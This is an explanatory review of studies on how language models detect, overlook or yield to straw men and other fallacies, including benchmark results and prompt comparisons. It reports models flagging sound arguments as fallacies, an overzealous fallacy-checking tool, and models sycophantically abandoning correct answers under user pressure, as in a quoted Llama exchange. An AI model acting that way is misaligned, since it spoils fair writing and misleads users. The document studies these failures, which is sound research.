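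Poliakov and Shvai (2025), in *MisSynth*, fine-tuned smaller models on new fallacious assumptions, which a language model wrote from retrieved passages of the misrepresented studies. Llama 3.1 8B gained more than 35 percentage points of F1 at naming the fallacy in Missci. But the test supplies the faulty assumption, so the gain doesn't show whether the model would find the fault itself or leave an accurate claim alone.

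### Jokes, ordinary sentences and over-analysis

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, measured false alarms on a larger scale. Their benchmark, SmartyPat-Bench, contains 502 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask deliberately silly science questions, such as why meteors always land in craters. The researchers labelled each post with one or more of 14 fallacies. They added 502 logically sound sentences of similar length from ordinary web pages, then asked nine models which fallacies, if any, each text contained.

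All nine models caught nearly all of the jokes but also flagged many of the ordinary sentences. One of these sentences advised beginners to start with a flat board. Claude 3.7 said the advice was too general and called it an accident fallacy, which means using a general rule rigidly where it doesn't apply.

Some of the nine were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Xu and colleagues report that these tended to over-analyse, applying standards so strict that they flagged harmless sentences. The table compares three reasoning models with a model from the same developer that answers directly. The naming score rises with correct labels and falls with wrong ones, with more weight on the labels a model lists first, so a negative score is better the closer it is to zero.

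| Direct model and reasoning model | Detection F1 | Naming score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 | 0.93 and about 0.85 | −174 and −129 |
| Claude 3.7 and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 0.87 and 0.86 | −254 and −236 |
| GPT-4o and o3-mini | about 0.86 and 0.89 | −126 and −8 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that direct models are better at detection and reasoning models are better at naming. The naming scores support this in all three pairs, although the scoring favours models that give few labels, and o3-mini gave the fewest. The detection scores are more mixed. The direct model leads by a wide margin for DeepSeek and a tiny one for Claude, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, beat GPT-4o.

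F1 also understates how serious the false alarms are. Half the texts were fallacious, so a model that flagged every text would score 0.67. If a model found all 502 jokes, an F1 of 0.93 would mean it also flagged about 14% of the sound sentences, and an F1 of 0.85 would mean about 35%.

Those rates are high for such an easy contrast, because the sound sentences were not arguments that resembled fallacies, and many were presumably not arguments at all. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model given a fallacy task may respond as if a fallacy must be present. That would fit the MissciPlus result, but they support it with an example rather than an experiment that changes the question.

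SmartyPat-Bench has no straw man class. Its closest class is contextomy, or quoting out of context, which here mostly means taking a saying too literally, as in asking whether an apple a day will prevent someone from getting a PhD. Models identified it in about 8% of cases on average, the lowest rate for any of the 14 fallacies. This is weak evidence about straw men because the examples mostly misread sayings rather than an opponent's position, but both tasks require comparing a stated meaning with an intended one.

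### Training on matched pairs

Singh (2026) tried to reduce false alarms by changing the training data. The study, *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, comes from the student workshop at ACL 2026, a leading language technology conference. Singh noticed that models trained on CoCoLoFa flagged sound arguments containing words such as "therefore" or "doctor", and used GPT-4 to write 703 pairs of arguments that share a topic and most of their structure but differ in whether the reasoning holds. In one pair, a man hasn't eaten for 12 hours, "so he is probably hungry" or "so he must be a terrible guitar player", and a model can't tell the two arguments apart by the word "so" because both contain it.

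Singh fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a fairly small language model, with and without the pairs. The main test used 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit. Half were fallacious, and about 60% of the sound ones contained misleading cues such as "experts say".

| Training data | Sound arguments flagged, out of 150 | Fallacies found |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa only | 96 (64%) | 84% |
| CoCoLoFa and the pairs | 54 (36%) | 100% |
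| CoCoLoFa and the pairs, each repeated three times | 40 (26.7%) | 95.3% |

The fall from 64% to 26.7% is a relative cut of 58%, and the model also found more real fallacies. F1 on CoCoLoFa's own test comments barely changed, from 86.2% to 86.6%, so almost none of the improvement would have been visible on the ordinary benchmark. However, Singh trained each version only once, and results can vary between training runs.

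After training on the pairs, the model still flagged fair concerns about who had funded research as ad hominem, and treated some slippery slope arguments as unfounded even when they came with evidence.

Singh also tested two Llama models on the same 300 arguments, and the prompt affected the results more than the pairs did.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, false alarms | Llama 3.3 70B, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
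| "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?" | 54% | 74% |
| Four worked examples added | 20.7% | 34% |
| Choose between "valid" and "fallacy", each briefly defined | 9.3% | 18.7% |

The best prompt is only a few lines long. It differs from the plain question mainly in naming "valid" as a possible answer and defining the word. With it, both Llama models raised fewer false alarms than the small, specially trained model and still found at least 98% of the fallacies. Singh argues that users can't be expected to engineer their prompts, which favours the small model because it needs no prompt engineering. But anyone asking a chatbot about a possible straw man could copy the approach by asking whether the reply is a fair response or a straw man. Singh didn't test that wording.

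The paper lists the straw man among the fallacies its pairs cover, but gives no separate results for it. The examples it prints are single arguments with no opponent, so they could not teach a model to check a reply against the original position. A pair that could teach this would keep Ben's reply the same but change Ana's statement from one street to the whole city, so that a model would have to read her words to judge both cases correctly.

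### Sound arguments that resemble fallacies

Benchmarks can miss false alarms if their fair items are too easy. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) had two annotators read 183 texts classed as fallacy-free in four benchmarks, including MAFALDA and CoCoLoFa. Only three were sound arguments that used the same pattern of reasoning as one of the fallacies in the study. The rest were mostly unrelated arguments, bare opinions and fragments.

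A climate argument that cites a climatologist has the same pattern as one that cites a talk-show host, but only the second is a fallacious appeal to authority. An ordinary benchmark contains hardly any legitimate appeals to authority, so a model could score well by flagging every appeal as a fallacy.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the missing sound arguments for eight types of fallacy, which did not include the straw man. Human annotators accepted 67 of 72 sampled arguments as valid. Three language models and ModernBERT, a small model fine-tuned on CoCoLoFa, then judged these arguments and CoCoLoFa's ordinary fair comments.

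| Model | Ordinary fair comments flagged | Sound look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 58.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 is much newer than the models in most fallacy studies, but it still flagged about a quarter of ordinary fair comments. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made their results worse or better.

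These figures come from a prompt that asked for the type of fallacy. When the prompt asked only whether a fallacy was present, all three language models flagged the look-alikes 8 to 33 percentage points less often than the ordinary comments. Singh and colleagues therefore don't treat any single false-alarm rate as a stable property of a model. They put more weight on a comparison between sets of generated arguments, in which the models still responded strongly to the pattern an argument used.

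A fair reply can look like a straw man when it restates an opponent's view bluntly and then attacks it. For example, "So you want to ban cars from the whole city" is a fair restatement if Ana does want a citywide ban. A test without such replies can't distinguish a model that checks what the opponent said from one that flags every blunt restatement.

### How many flags would be right?

Even a moderate false-alarm rate can swamp the correct flags, because most replies are not straw men. Suppose 20 replies out of 200 are, and a model finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the rest:

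- Right flags: 90% of 20 = 18
- Wrong flags: 15% of 180 = 27
- Precision: 18 / (18 + 27) = 40%

The model misses only two straw men, but three of every five replies it flags are fair. A writer who trusted every flag would fix 18 straw men and weaken or delete 27 fair replies.

The next table uses the same 200 replies and 90% recall and varies only the false-alarm rate. The measured rates come from tests of other fallacies, so the results are illustrations, not estimates for straw men.

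| False-alarm rate | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% (15% after a 58% relative cut) | 11 | 62% |
| 9.3% (Llama 3.1 8B, best prompt) | 17 | 51% |
| 15% (the example above) | 27 | 40% |
| 24.1% (Claude Sonnet 5, ordinary comments) | 43 | 30% |
| 74% (Llama 3.3 70B, plain question) | 133 | 12% |

A relative cut as large as the one Singh achieved would help substantially here, but more than a third of the flags would still be wrong. That may be acceptable if someone rereads the original after each flag, because the wrong flags would take only a little of their time. A tool that rewrote replies automatically would damage the fair ones it flagged by mistake.

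### RoastMyPost

RoastMyPost, a web tool released in December 2025, runs several automatic checks on blog posts, including a fallacy check that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool splits a post into chunks and analyses each one separately. It then processes the whole post, removes some of its comments and writes a summary.

Several early users complained about the fallacy check. One said it kept flagging unjustified leaps in the introduction, presumably because it hadn't processed the second half of the post, where the justifications were. Another reported output denying that GPT-5 and Grok 4 existed. A third advised switching it off because it flagged sound passages so often. These are only a handful of complaints, and nobody measured an error rate, but one would expect such errors from a model that judges a passage without its context.

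The developer agreed that the check was "very overzealous" and scaled it back. This overzealousness was partly deliberate, because the developer had assumed that showing too many errors was better than showing too few. Splitting the text into chunks also contributed. It makes the analysis quick because the chunks can run in parallel, but it can separate a claim from its support. If a post quotes an opponent at the start and answers them later, it could also separate the reply from the original position.

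One user suggested using the chunks only to find suspected fallacies, then checking whether each was still a fallacy in the context of the whole post. In the example of 200 replies, a second check that removed 20 of the 27 wrong flags and two of the 18 right ones would raise precision from 40% to 70%. The developer liked the idea but said the tool's final step already did something similar and needed a lot more tuning. So giving a model the full text had not been enough to stop the false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, gave somewhat better results in tests but cost much more.

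Even the whole post may not be enough to tell whether an argument is a straw man. A blogger who criticises someone else's essay may quote only one line of it or none, and the fallacy check doesn't search the web. A second check would need the essay as well as the post.

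## Do models notice a straw man when nobody asks them to look?

Models usually don't notice, judging by the one large test of unprompted recognition that covers straw men. The four models with separate results noticed between 22% and 38% of the straw men in staged conversations. All four are old, and the test contains no fair replies, so it can't show how often they would have objected to one. In other experiments, models gave up correct answers under pressure from a user. No published test seems to cover the case that matters most to someone drafting a reply, where the user misdescribes an absent opponent.

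### Conversations with a fallacy in them

In RoastMyPost and the benchmarks discussed so far, the model is told to look for faults. In *Beyond Detection*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens without that instruction. They built ISFallacy, a set of short scenes in Chinese in which one character commits one of six types of fallacy: straw man, ad hominem, appeal to emotion, faulty generalisation, red herring (changing the subject) or false dilemma (offering two options when there are more).

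GPT-4-Turbo drafted the scenarios, with instructions to make each fallacy as subtle as possible. Three annotators then edited them, discarded about 12%, and cut phrases such as "a tit-for-tat argument" that might give the fallacy away. This left 1,260 base scenarios, 210 for each type. Combining every scenario with five relationships between the characters and eight personality traits gives 50,400 versions, hence the advertised figure of 50,000. The main results match counts out of 1,260, so they seem to use only the base scenarios.

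In one of the straw man scenes, a father says at dinner that his son Xiao Ming should spend no more than an hour a day online, because too much harms his studies and health. Xiao Ming answers that his father talks as if he only plays games and watches videos, when he often goes online for homework and classes.

The model plays the character on the receiving end, here the father, and the test has two stages:

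1. The model replies to the fallacy in its own words.
2. An interviewer, introduced as a trusted close friend, asks whether the model would now do what the fallacy was meant to bring about (here, reconsider the limit) and why.

Niu and colleagues added the second stage because a model might register the fault but leave it out of a polite reply.

GPT-4-Turbo also judges the answers. Its prompt states which fallacy the scene contains and explains it, so the judge doesn't have to find it. A model counts as aware if it does any one of three things: says that there is a fallacy, names the type, or explains what is wrong with the reasoning in that situation. On a sample of 1,200 answers, the judge agreed well with human assessors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The score is then:

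awareness rate = aware cases / (all cases − indeterminate cases)

The indeterminate cases are those where the model refused to engage, for example because a topic was politically sensitive.

| Model | Fallacies found when asked | Noticed in stage one | Noticed after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.60% | 11.59% | 21.35% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 94.29% | 18.73% | 27.06% |
| GLM-4 | 59.49% | 13.97% | 31.83% |
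| Llama 3 70B | 86.27% | 29.44% | 38.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.94% | 36.03% | 52.69% |
| Average | 80.52% | 21.95% | 34.22% |

Niu and colleagues report an average of 34.22%. The stage-one average of about 22% is probably closer to what a user would see, since users don't normally ask the model for its reasons afterwards.

GPT-4-Turbo is the oddest case. It drafted the scenes and found a fallacy in about 1,188 of the 1,260 when asked, but it detected one in only about 341 when playing the target.

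DeepSeek-R1, the newest of the five models, dates from January 2025, and its results give some reason to expect better from later ones. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture but lacks R1's extra training in reasoning, reached only 37.0% after both stages. If that training explains the difference, current reasoning models may well score higher than any in the table, but Niu and colleagues didn't test them.

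### Straw men were about average, and friendly scenes were worst

Niu and colleagues write that straw men were among the fallacies the models noticed most, but their detailed figures, which leave out DeepSeek-R1, don't really support this.

| Model | Straw man | All six fallacies | False dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21.90% | 21.35% | 38.57% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 25.71% | 27.06% | 51.90% |
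| GLM-4 | 30.00% | 31.83% | 57.62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.62% | 38.17% | 54.29% |

The straw man rate is within two percentage points of the average for every model. It ranks second or third out of six, but far behind false dilemma, which has a visible "either... or" that makes it easier to recognise. In stage one alone, the models noticed 10% to 30% of the straw men.

The social setting made more difference. Averaged over the same four models and all six fallacies, awareness was 41% in scenes of open conflict, 24% in scenes of cooperation and 20% in scenes where the characters were working out a compromise. Niu and colleagues suggest that confrontation makes models more alert, but they also say that the fallacies in friendly scenes tend to be more indirect, which may make them harder to notice. The figures can't separate these explanations because the scenes differ in both respects. Someone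 asking a chatbot to help with a reply is presumably closer to a cooperative scene than a hostile one, so the lower awareness in cooperative scenes is discouraging.

Personality mattered even more. In a smaller experiment that seems to have used 90 straw men, GPT-4-Turbo noticed 30% of them with no added trait, 54% when told to play a "critical" character, and none when told to play an "insecure" one. This suggests that the test partly measures how a model portrays a certain kind of person. An insecure father might well let his son's exaggeration pass, and a model that plays him that way is following its instructions.

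### How much of the gap is real?

Niu and colleagues compare their 34.22% with an average F1 of 88.54% for detection, and conclude that models are good at finding fallacies when asked but poor at noticing them in conversation. The detection figures need closer examination.

For each model, the reported precision and recall are identical. GPT-4-Turbo has 94.29% for both, and an F1 of 97.06%. That can't be right as it stands, because the harmonic mean of two equal numbers is the same number. But 97.06% is exactly what comes out if precision was really 100%:

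F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.9429 / (1 + 0.9429) = 0.9706

The other four F1 scores fit the same pattern. Precision is automatically 100% when every item contains a fallacy, because no flag can be wrong, so the detection test evidently included no fair dialogues. Recall is therefore the informative measure, and it averages 80.52%. Using recall instead of F1 shrinks the gap from 54 percentage points to 46.

A worse problem is that a program that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on such a test. Models often flag sound arguments, so an unknown part of that 80.52% may come from a tendency to say yes. The awareness test has the same weakness, because a model that disagreed with everything its partner said would get the top score. DeepSeek-R1 may be better than the others at noticing straw men or just more likely to disagree, and the same is true of GPT-4-Turbo in its "critical" role.

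The comparison shows that these models behave very differently with and without the question, but not how much of that difference is in recognising fallacies. Fair versions of the scenes would help to settle that. In Xiao Ming's case, the father would only need to actually say that his son does nothing online but play.

### Polite answers that never mention the fallacy

In one of the scenes, a character dismisses a supporter of teaching philosophy in high schools by saying that people without training in philosophy can hardly judge the matter correctly. The model, playing the supporter, refuses to drop the proposal, but only repeats its benefits and doesn't remark on the personal attack. Niu and colleagues classify this response as unaware, and they stress that resisting a fallacy is different from recognising it.

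If the score is meant to test whether people can manipulate a model with bad arguments, this model did well. But if it is meant to test whether a model will help a user send a straw man, the model's silence is a failure, because the false attribution stays in the text.

A reply to a straw man can also fall in between. Suppose the father says, "I know you do your homework online. It's the rest of the evening that worries me." He has corrected the misrepresentation without accusing his son of anything, and this may be the best reply available. Under the published criteria, it might or might not count as aware. The criteria don't require the word "fallacy", since the sample answer marked as aware just objects that ten people can't represent a whole market. But a judge might reject the father's reply because it doesn't explain his son's mistake.

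Another difficulty with the scene is that homework is a good objection to a flat one-hour limit, even though Xiao Ming exaggerates what his father said. A sensible father might reconsider the limit for that reason, yet reconsidering it is listed as the "misguided behavior" that the fallacy was supposed to cause.

Niu and colleagues also tried a stricter standard on DeepSeek-R1. To pass, the model had to say that there was a fallacy, name its type correctly, explain the faulty reasoning and specify the condition under which the fallacy occurs. Its stage-one rate fell from 36.03% to 2.10%. They take this as a sign that the problem is deeper than the main results suggest. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone does all four in everyday conversation.

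There is a similar scoring problem in research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, collected Reddit comments telling people that they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. They had GPT-5.6 Terra reword the comments to engage more openly with the person's point of view. The reworded comments kept the same verdict in 97.9% of cases, but scored as much more sycophantic on common measures of "social" sycophancy. In an experiment with 200 participants, reworded versions of human comments scored 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point quality scale. Participants also thought the person in the wrong would be more likely to listen to the reworded versions.

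*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, is designed to distinguish acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. A similar distinction would work for straw men. The judge would check only whether the reply corrects the false attribution, however gently the father puts it.

### Giving up a right answer

*Truth or Sophistry?* introduces LoFa, a benchmark that measures how well models resist fallacious arguments. It pairs 1,952 factual questions with fallacious arguments for a wrong answer, so switching to that answer is clearly an error. A program fetched true facts about each question from Wikipedia, and DeepSeek-R1 invented false claims that supported the wrong answer. Ten language-model writers, each assigned a different fallacy, combined these into persuasive arguments. Another model sent back any argument that lacked its intended fallacy.

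The test filters out cases where the model would have failed anyway:

1. The model answers the question, and the test continues only if it is right.
2. The model hears the false claim with no argument attached. If it accepts the claim, the test ends.
3. The model hears up to three fallacious arguments and answers the question again after each.

The resistance score is the share of cases reaching the third step in which the model never switches to the wrong answer. Switching to "don't know" counts as resisting.

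| Model | Resistance to straw men | Average over ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | about 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85% | 89% |

The smallest Llama model rejected the bare claim but then gave up more than half of the answers it had known. All six models did worse against straw men than against the average fallacy. Prompting GPT-4 to think step by step raised its resistance to straw men by 13 points on one of the four question sets, the largest gain for any fallacy.

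It is less clear that the straw man itself caused the damage. The printed example is about the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, which is oxygen. The argument begins with the claim that "proponents of oxygen's dominance" rely on the oxygen in water and air, which are not part of the crust. Nobody in the conversation has said this, so it works as a hollow man. The next part gives the proponents' real reason quite accurately, that oxygen makes up 46% of the crust by weight, but dismisses it on the grounds that silicon matters more to the structure of rock. This dismissal is closer to changing the meaning of "abundant" than to misreporting anyone.

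A model can also pass this test by recalling the relevant chemistry, without noticing that the argument misrepresents someone's view. The benchmark has no control in which an argument without a fallacy uses the same invented facts to support the same wrong answer. So some of the models may have given in to three rounds of confident falsehoods, regardless of whether the arguments were fallacious.

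Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023), in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, compared fallacious and logical persuasion in debates on 100 contested topics, such as whether declawing cats should be legal. Fallacious arguments convinced the model more often than logical ones did, by 41% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for GPT-4. But those topics have no agreed answer, so a model that changes its position hasn't clearly made a mistake. The straw man was also just one of many fallacies the persuader could use, and the paper gives no separate result for it.

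A model can also notice a trick and still give in to it. In one transcript from *Truth or Sophistry?*, the persuader tells a 70B Llama model that Brazil hosted the 2022 World Cup in spirit. The model replies "I see what you're doing here!" and correctly explains what hosting means. Two rounds later it praises the persuader's "semantic pivots", concedes that Brazil is hosting in a sense, and changes its answer from Qatar to Brazil. This is a single case, and the fallacy is equivocation rather than a straw man. In the philosophy scene, by contrast, the model kept its position without noticing the trick.

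### The same dispute, from inside and outside

How a model handles a bad argument may also depend on who presents it. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's answer and reasoning in two ways. In the first, a user presented them as a challenge to the answer the model had just given. In the second, the model judged both answers side by side.

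Seven of the eight models adopted the opposing answer more often when it came from a user in conversation than when they acted as a judge, although the overall difference wasn't statistically significant for two of them. GPT-4.1 adopted it 36.2% of the time in conversation and 26.5% as a judge. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 86.0% and 56.5%. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, at 37.6% in conversation and 46.1% as a judge.

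Switching is a mistake only if the first answer was right. Averaged over the eight models:

| | User's rebuttal | Side-by-side judging |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 45% | 31% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 66% | 56% |
| Difference | 21 points | 25 points |

Models acting as outside judges abandoned far fewer right answers, but they also corrected fewer wrong ones. Their net advantage was therefore about four points, a good deal smaller than the drop in abandoned right answers.

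Models switched answers 84.5% of the time when the user simply asserted a different one, such as "the answer should be C", compared with 56% when the user gave a rebuttal with full reasoning. The simple assertions led models to abandon 76% of their right answers. Kim and Khashabi used scripted users and multiple-choice questions, and they caution that models may behave differently in open-ended conversation.

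Yielding to a user may be partly a side effect of treating what appears in a conversation as information, which is useful, and not just a tendency to please. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also took up claims they would otherwise have rejected when the prompt attributed the claims to a source other than the user. When the researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

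### When the user misdescribes someone who isn't there

Suppose Ben tells a chatbot that Ana wants to ban cars from the city and asks for a sharper reply. The chatbot has only Ben's account of what Ana said, whereas the model in Kim and Khashabi's experiments had its own answer to rely on. A model that treats the conversation as information will write against the ban.

That is hard to call a mistake when the model hasn't seen Ana's words. A chatbot that doubted every report of what somebody said would be close to useless. The model could still ask Ben for her exact words, or draft a conditional reply ("If you mean the whole city..."). But if Ben has pasted her message above his draft, the model can compare the two, and polishing the draft without comment is a clear failure.

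Neither version of this case seems to have a published test. The nearest evidence comes from personal disputes, where users describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. Isley and colleagues gave models such accounts from Reddit, both in the user's first person and in a neutral third person. They scored how often the model blamed the user less in the first-person version. A score of 0.5 means no lean, and higher scores mean the model sided with the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

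These models are much newer than those in the fallacy tests, and most showed no bias towards the person telling the story. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) found that two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, mostly leaned towards the user. Telling them to ignore the user's position didn't fix this. The bias fell sharply when they could see the answer of a copy that hadn't been told the user's position, although they sometimes overrode that answer in the user's favour.

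But an even-handed model can still accept a false account. The neutral version of a Reddit post retells the same events, so if the poster misrepresents what a sister said, the misrepresentation will probably appear in both versions. A model that accepts it both times gets a perfect 0.5, because the score measures whether a model favours "I" over "she", not whether it would check what the sister said.

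When Isley and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so it had begun to side with the user. When it reached a verdict first and then used a separate tool to reword it, the score was 0.48 and the reply was still much more receptive than before. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the same pattern. A model helping Ben should probably compare his draft with Ana's message before considering tact.

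Missing a straw man could affect more than the draft. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model made people less inclined to repair the relationship. The experiment didn't examine whether anyone had misdescribed the other person, who wasn't there to object.

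A direct test could borrow Kim and Khashabi's design. The model would receive Ana's message and Ben's reply twice, once as Ben's own draft with a request to polish it, and once as an exchange between two strangers with a request to judge whether the reply answers the message. If the test also included fair replies, it would show how many straw men the model lets through for a user and how many good replies it spoils. Ben can already run the second version himself by pasting both messages into a new conversation without saying which is his, though he should expect some false alarms because he is asking the model to look for a problem. Kim and Khashabi give similar advice to users who want to correct a model.

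## Can models state an opposing view in terms its holders accept?

Recent models can state well-known arguments recognisably, but there is little direct evidence on whether people who hold a view would accept a model's statement of it. Most tests rely on other judges, such as researchers, strangers or another language model. Some results suggest that models draw on what people usually argue about a topic, which is a poor guide to what a particular person argued.

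To rewrite Ben's reply so that it answers Ana, a model must be able to state her proposal in terms she would accept. If it removes the citywide ban but also leaves out her half-hour limit, Ben's new objection may sound more reasonable but still miss her proposal. He may then be harder to correct, because he thinks the model has already checked his reply.

### Passing as a believer

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, a demanding test of whether people understand a view they reject. It is named after Alan Turing's proposal that a computer should try to pass as human in conversation. In Caplan's description, quoted on the discussion forum LessWrong, he, a libertarian, would join a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. The liberal economist Paul Krugman would then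 try to pass as a libertarian among five libertarians.

People who hold a view should judge whether a restatement of it is fair, and Caplan's test uses such judges. But it only checks whether someone can pass as a typical holder of the view, so Ben could pass as a supporter of street closures and still get Ana's proposal wrong.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a simpler version run with American partisans in 2019. The researchers asked 902 people to write at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican. They assigned the party at random, so about half the writers were pretending, and offered a bonus to anyone who convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, earning up to $4 for correct answers.

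Readers did about as well as chance at telling the fake statements from the real ones, even when the statements were supposedly from their own party. Strong partisans were no worse at pretending than moderates.

This result is encouraging about how well the two sides know each other's positions, but the test was easy to pass. Readers called too many statements real, and they missed differences that let a statistical model tell real from fake about 70% of the time. They also couldn't ask questions. One commenter objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican" and asked how writing a paragraph was so different.

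The topic may matter too. Experimental History mentions two studies that asked people to list arguments rather than write personal statements. In Mike Yeomans's *The Straw Man Effect*, people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, but in a British study they were good at faking their views on covid vaccines, Brexit and veganism.

In 2024 the researchers also had GPT-4 do the readers' task on 48 of the statements. It was even more likely than the human readers to accept fakes as genuine, including one obvious caricature. This was a small test of an old model, but it is a reason for caution about the many studies that use a language model to judge whether a restatement is fair.

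### Strangers and acquaintances

Nobody seems to have given language models Caplan's full test, with an hour of questions from people who hold the view. The closest experiment is *Individual Turing Test* (2026), in which models imitated one person from data collected about them over time. Judges chose between the imitations and the person's real answers, which covered daily conversation and personal opinions.

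Five strangers chose the answers from one imitation method significantly more often than the person's real answers, while seven people who knew the person chose the real answers most often. There were very few judges, but the difference makes sense because a stranger can judge only whether an answer sounds like something a person would say. A stranger might similarly accept "Ana wants safer streets and cleaner air" because supporters of such closures often mention both, but Ana would know whether she had mentioned air.

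Another way to test understanding is to ask a model to apply a view to a case its holders never discussed, so that it can't just repeat a summary. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały described a world of sentient shapes in which shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses its angles. They asked seven models what would make this world just according to each of two political philosophers, John Rawls and Robert Nozick.

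Rawls and Nozick should judge the council's rules differently. Rawls allows inequalities only if there is fair equality of opportunity and the worst-off benefit most, so the rules look suspect under his theory. Nozick holds that inequality alone doesn't show injustice, and would ask whether anyone's rights had been violated. One of the 2024 models showed a sophisticated understanding, while others gave confused or generic answers. Asghari and Biały graded the answers themselves, as they would grade student essays. That is reasonable for published theories, because a specialist can check an answer against the books.

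### Laying out premises and conclusion

Argument reconstruction is a more structured kind of restatement. The model lists an argument's premises, including any that the speaker left unstated, and shows how they lead to the conclusion. Suppose Ana's only stated reason for the closure is that children would be safer. A reconstruction might be:

- Cars outside the school endanger children as they arrive.
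- Closing the street for that half hour would greatly reduce the danger.
- The extra safety is worth the inconvenience to drivers (unstated).
- So the city should close the street for that half hour.

This would help Ben, because his point about people getting to work is an objection to the third line, and he can make it without mentioning a citywide ban.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, automated this with a system called GAAR, short for generalised automatic argument reconstruction. It uses a language model for most of the work and a logic program for the rest:

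1. The model checks the argument for fallacies and explains any it finds.
2. It drafts a list of premises and a conclusion, using those explanations and a guide to types of argument. One version of the guide has four general types, such as deduction and analogy, and another has 60 everyday types from Walton's work.
3. It translates the draft into formal logic. A SAT solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks whether the premises guarantee the conclusion. If they don't, the model redrafts.
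4. The solver removes any premise that no valid proof needs, and the model translates the remaining ones back into ordinary language.
5. The model compares the result with the original text. If the reconstruction isn't faithful, the model gets feedback and returns to the second step.

GAAR checks for fallacies first because a faithful reconstruction has to preserve the argument's faults. For example, someone might reason that if it is snowing then it is cold, and it is cold, so it must be snowing. A model told to make this argument valid would have to add a premise such as "It is only ever cold when it snows", which the speaker never claimed. GAAR therefore skips the validity check for faults of logical form like this one. AAR, an earlier system that assumed every argument was a sound deduction, failed to reconstruct 81.6% of informal fallacies properly.

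Starting with a fallacy check also carries a risk, because models often flag sound arguments as fallacious. A false alarm could lead the model to add a fault to an argument that had none. Ryu and colleagues partly guard against this by letting the model revise its verdict if several rounds of redrafting fail.

Many good arguments make their conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. For these, the guide tells the model to add a linking premise, roughly "If these premises are true, the conclusion is true." That makes almost any argument valid, so passing the third step says little about whether the reconstruction is what the speaker meant. The fifth step has to establish that, and it uses three criteria:

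- Accuracy: the premises and conclusion don't misinterpret the original.
- Completeness: no premise that the argument needs is missing.
- Parsimony: there are no unnecessary premises.

Ryu and colleagues added these after finding that a single, coarser criterion missed too many errors. By GPT-5.2's assessment, 44.2% of the earlier reconstructions misrepresented a premise, 20.0% left out an essential one and 48.3% included an unnecessary one. In their example of a misrepresented premise, "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" becomes "All medicines reduce cold symptoms". Ben makes the same kind of mistake when he replaces one street with a whole city.

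A judge model compared two reconstructions of the same argument and chose the more faithful one. The last column of the table gives the share of these comparisons that each method won against GAAR's four-type version, excluding ties. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally faithful.

| Method | Valid reconstructions | Comparisons won against GAAR |
|---|---|---|
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 39.2% | 32.1% |
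| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted, no reasoning | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |

GAAR's reconstructions were all valid, but they were only very slightly more faithful than those of the best prompted models. Someone who only wants a fair restatement could probably do about as well by asking a strong model directly. Validity doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since AAR's reconstructions were always valid but by far the least faithful.

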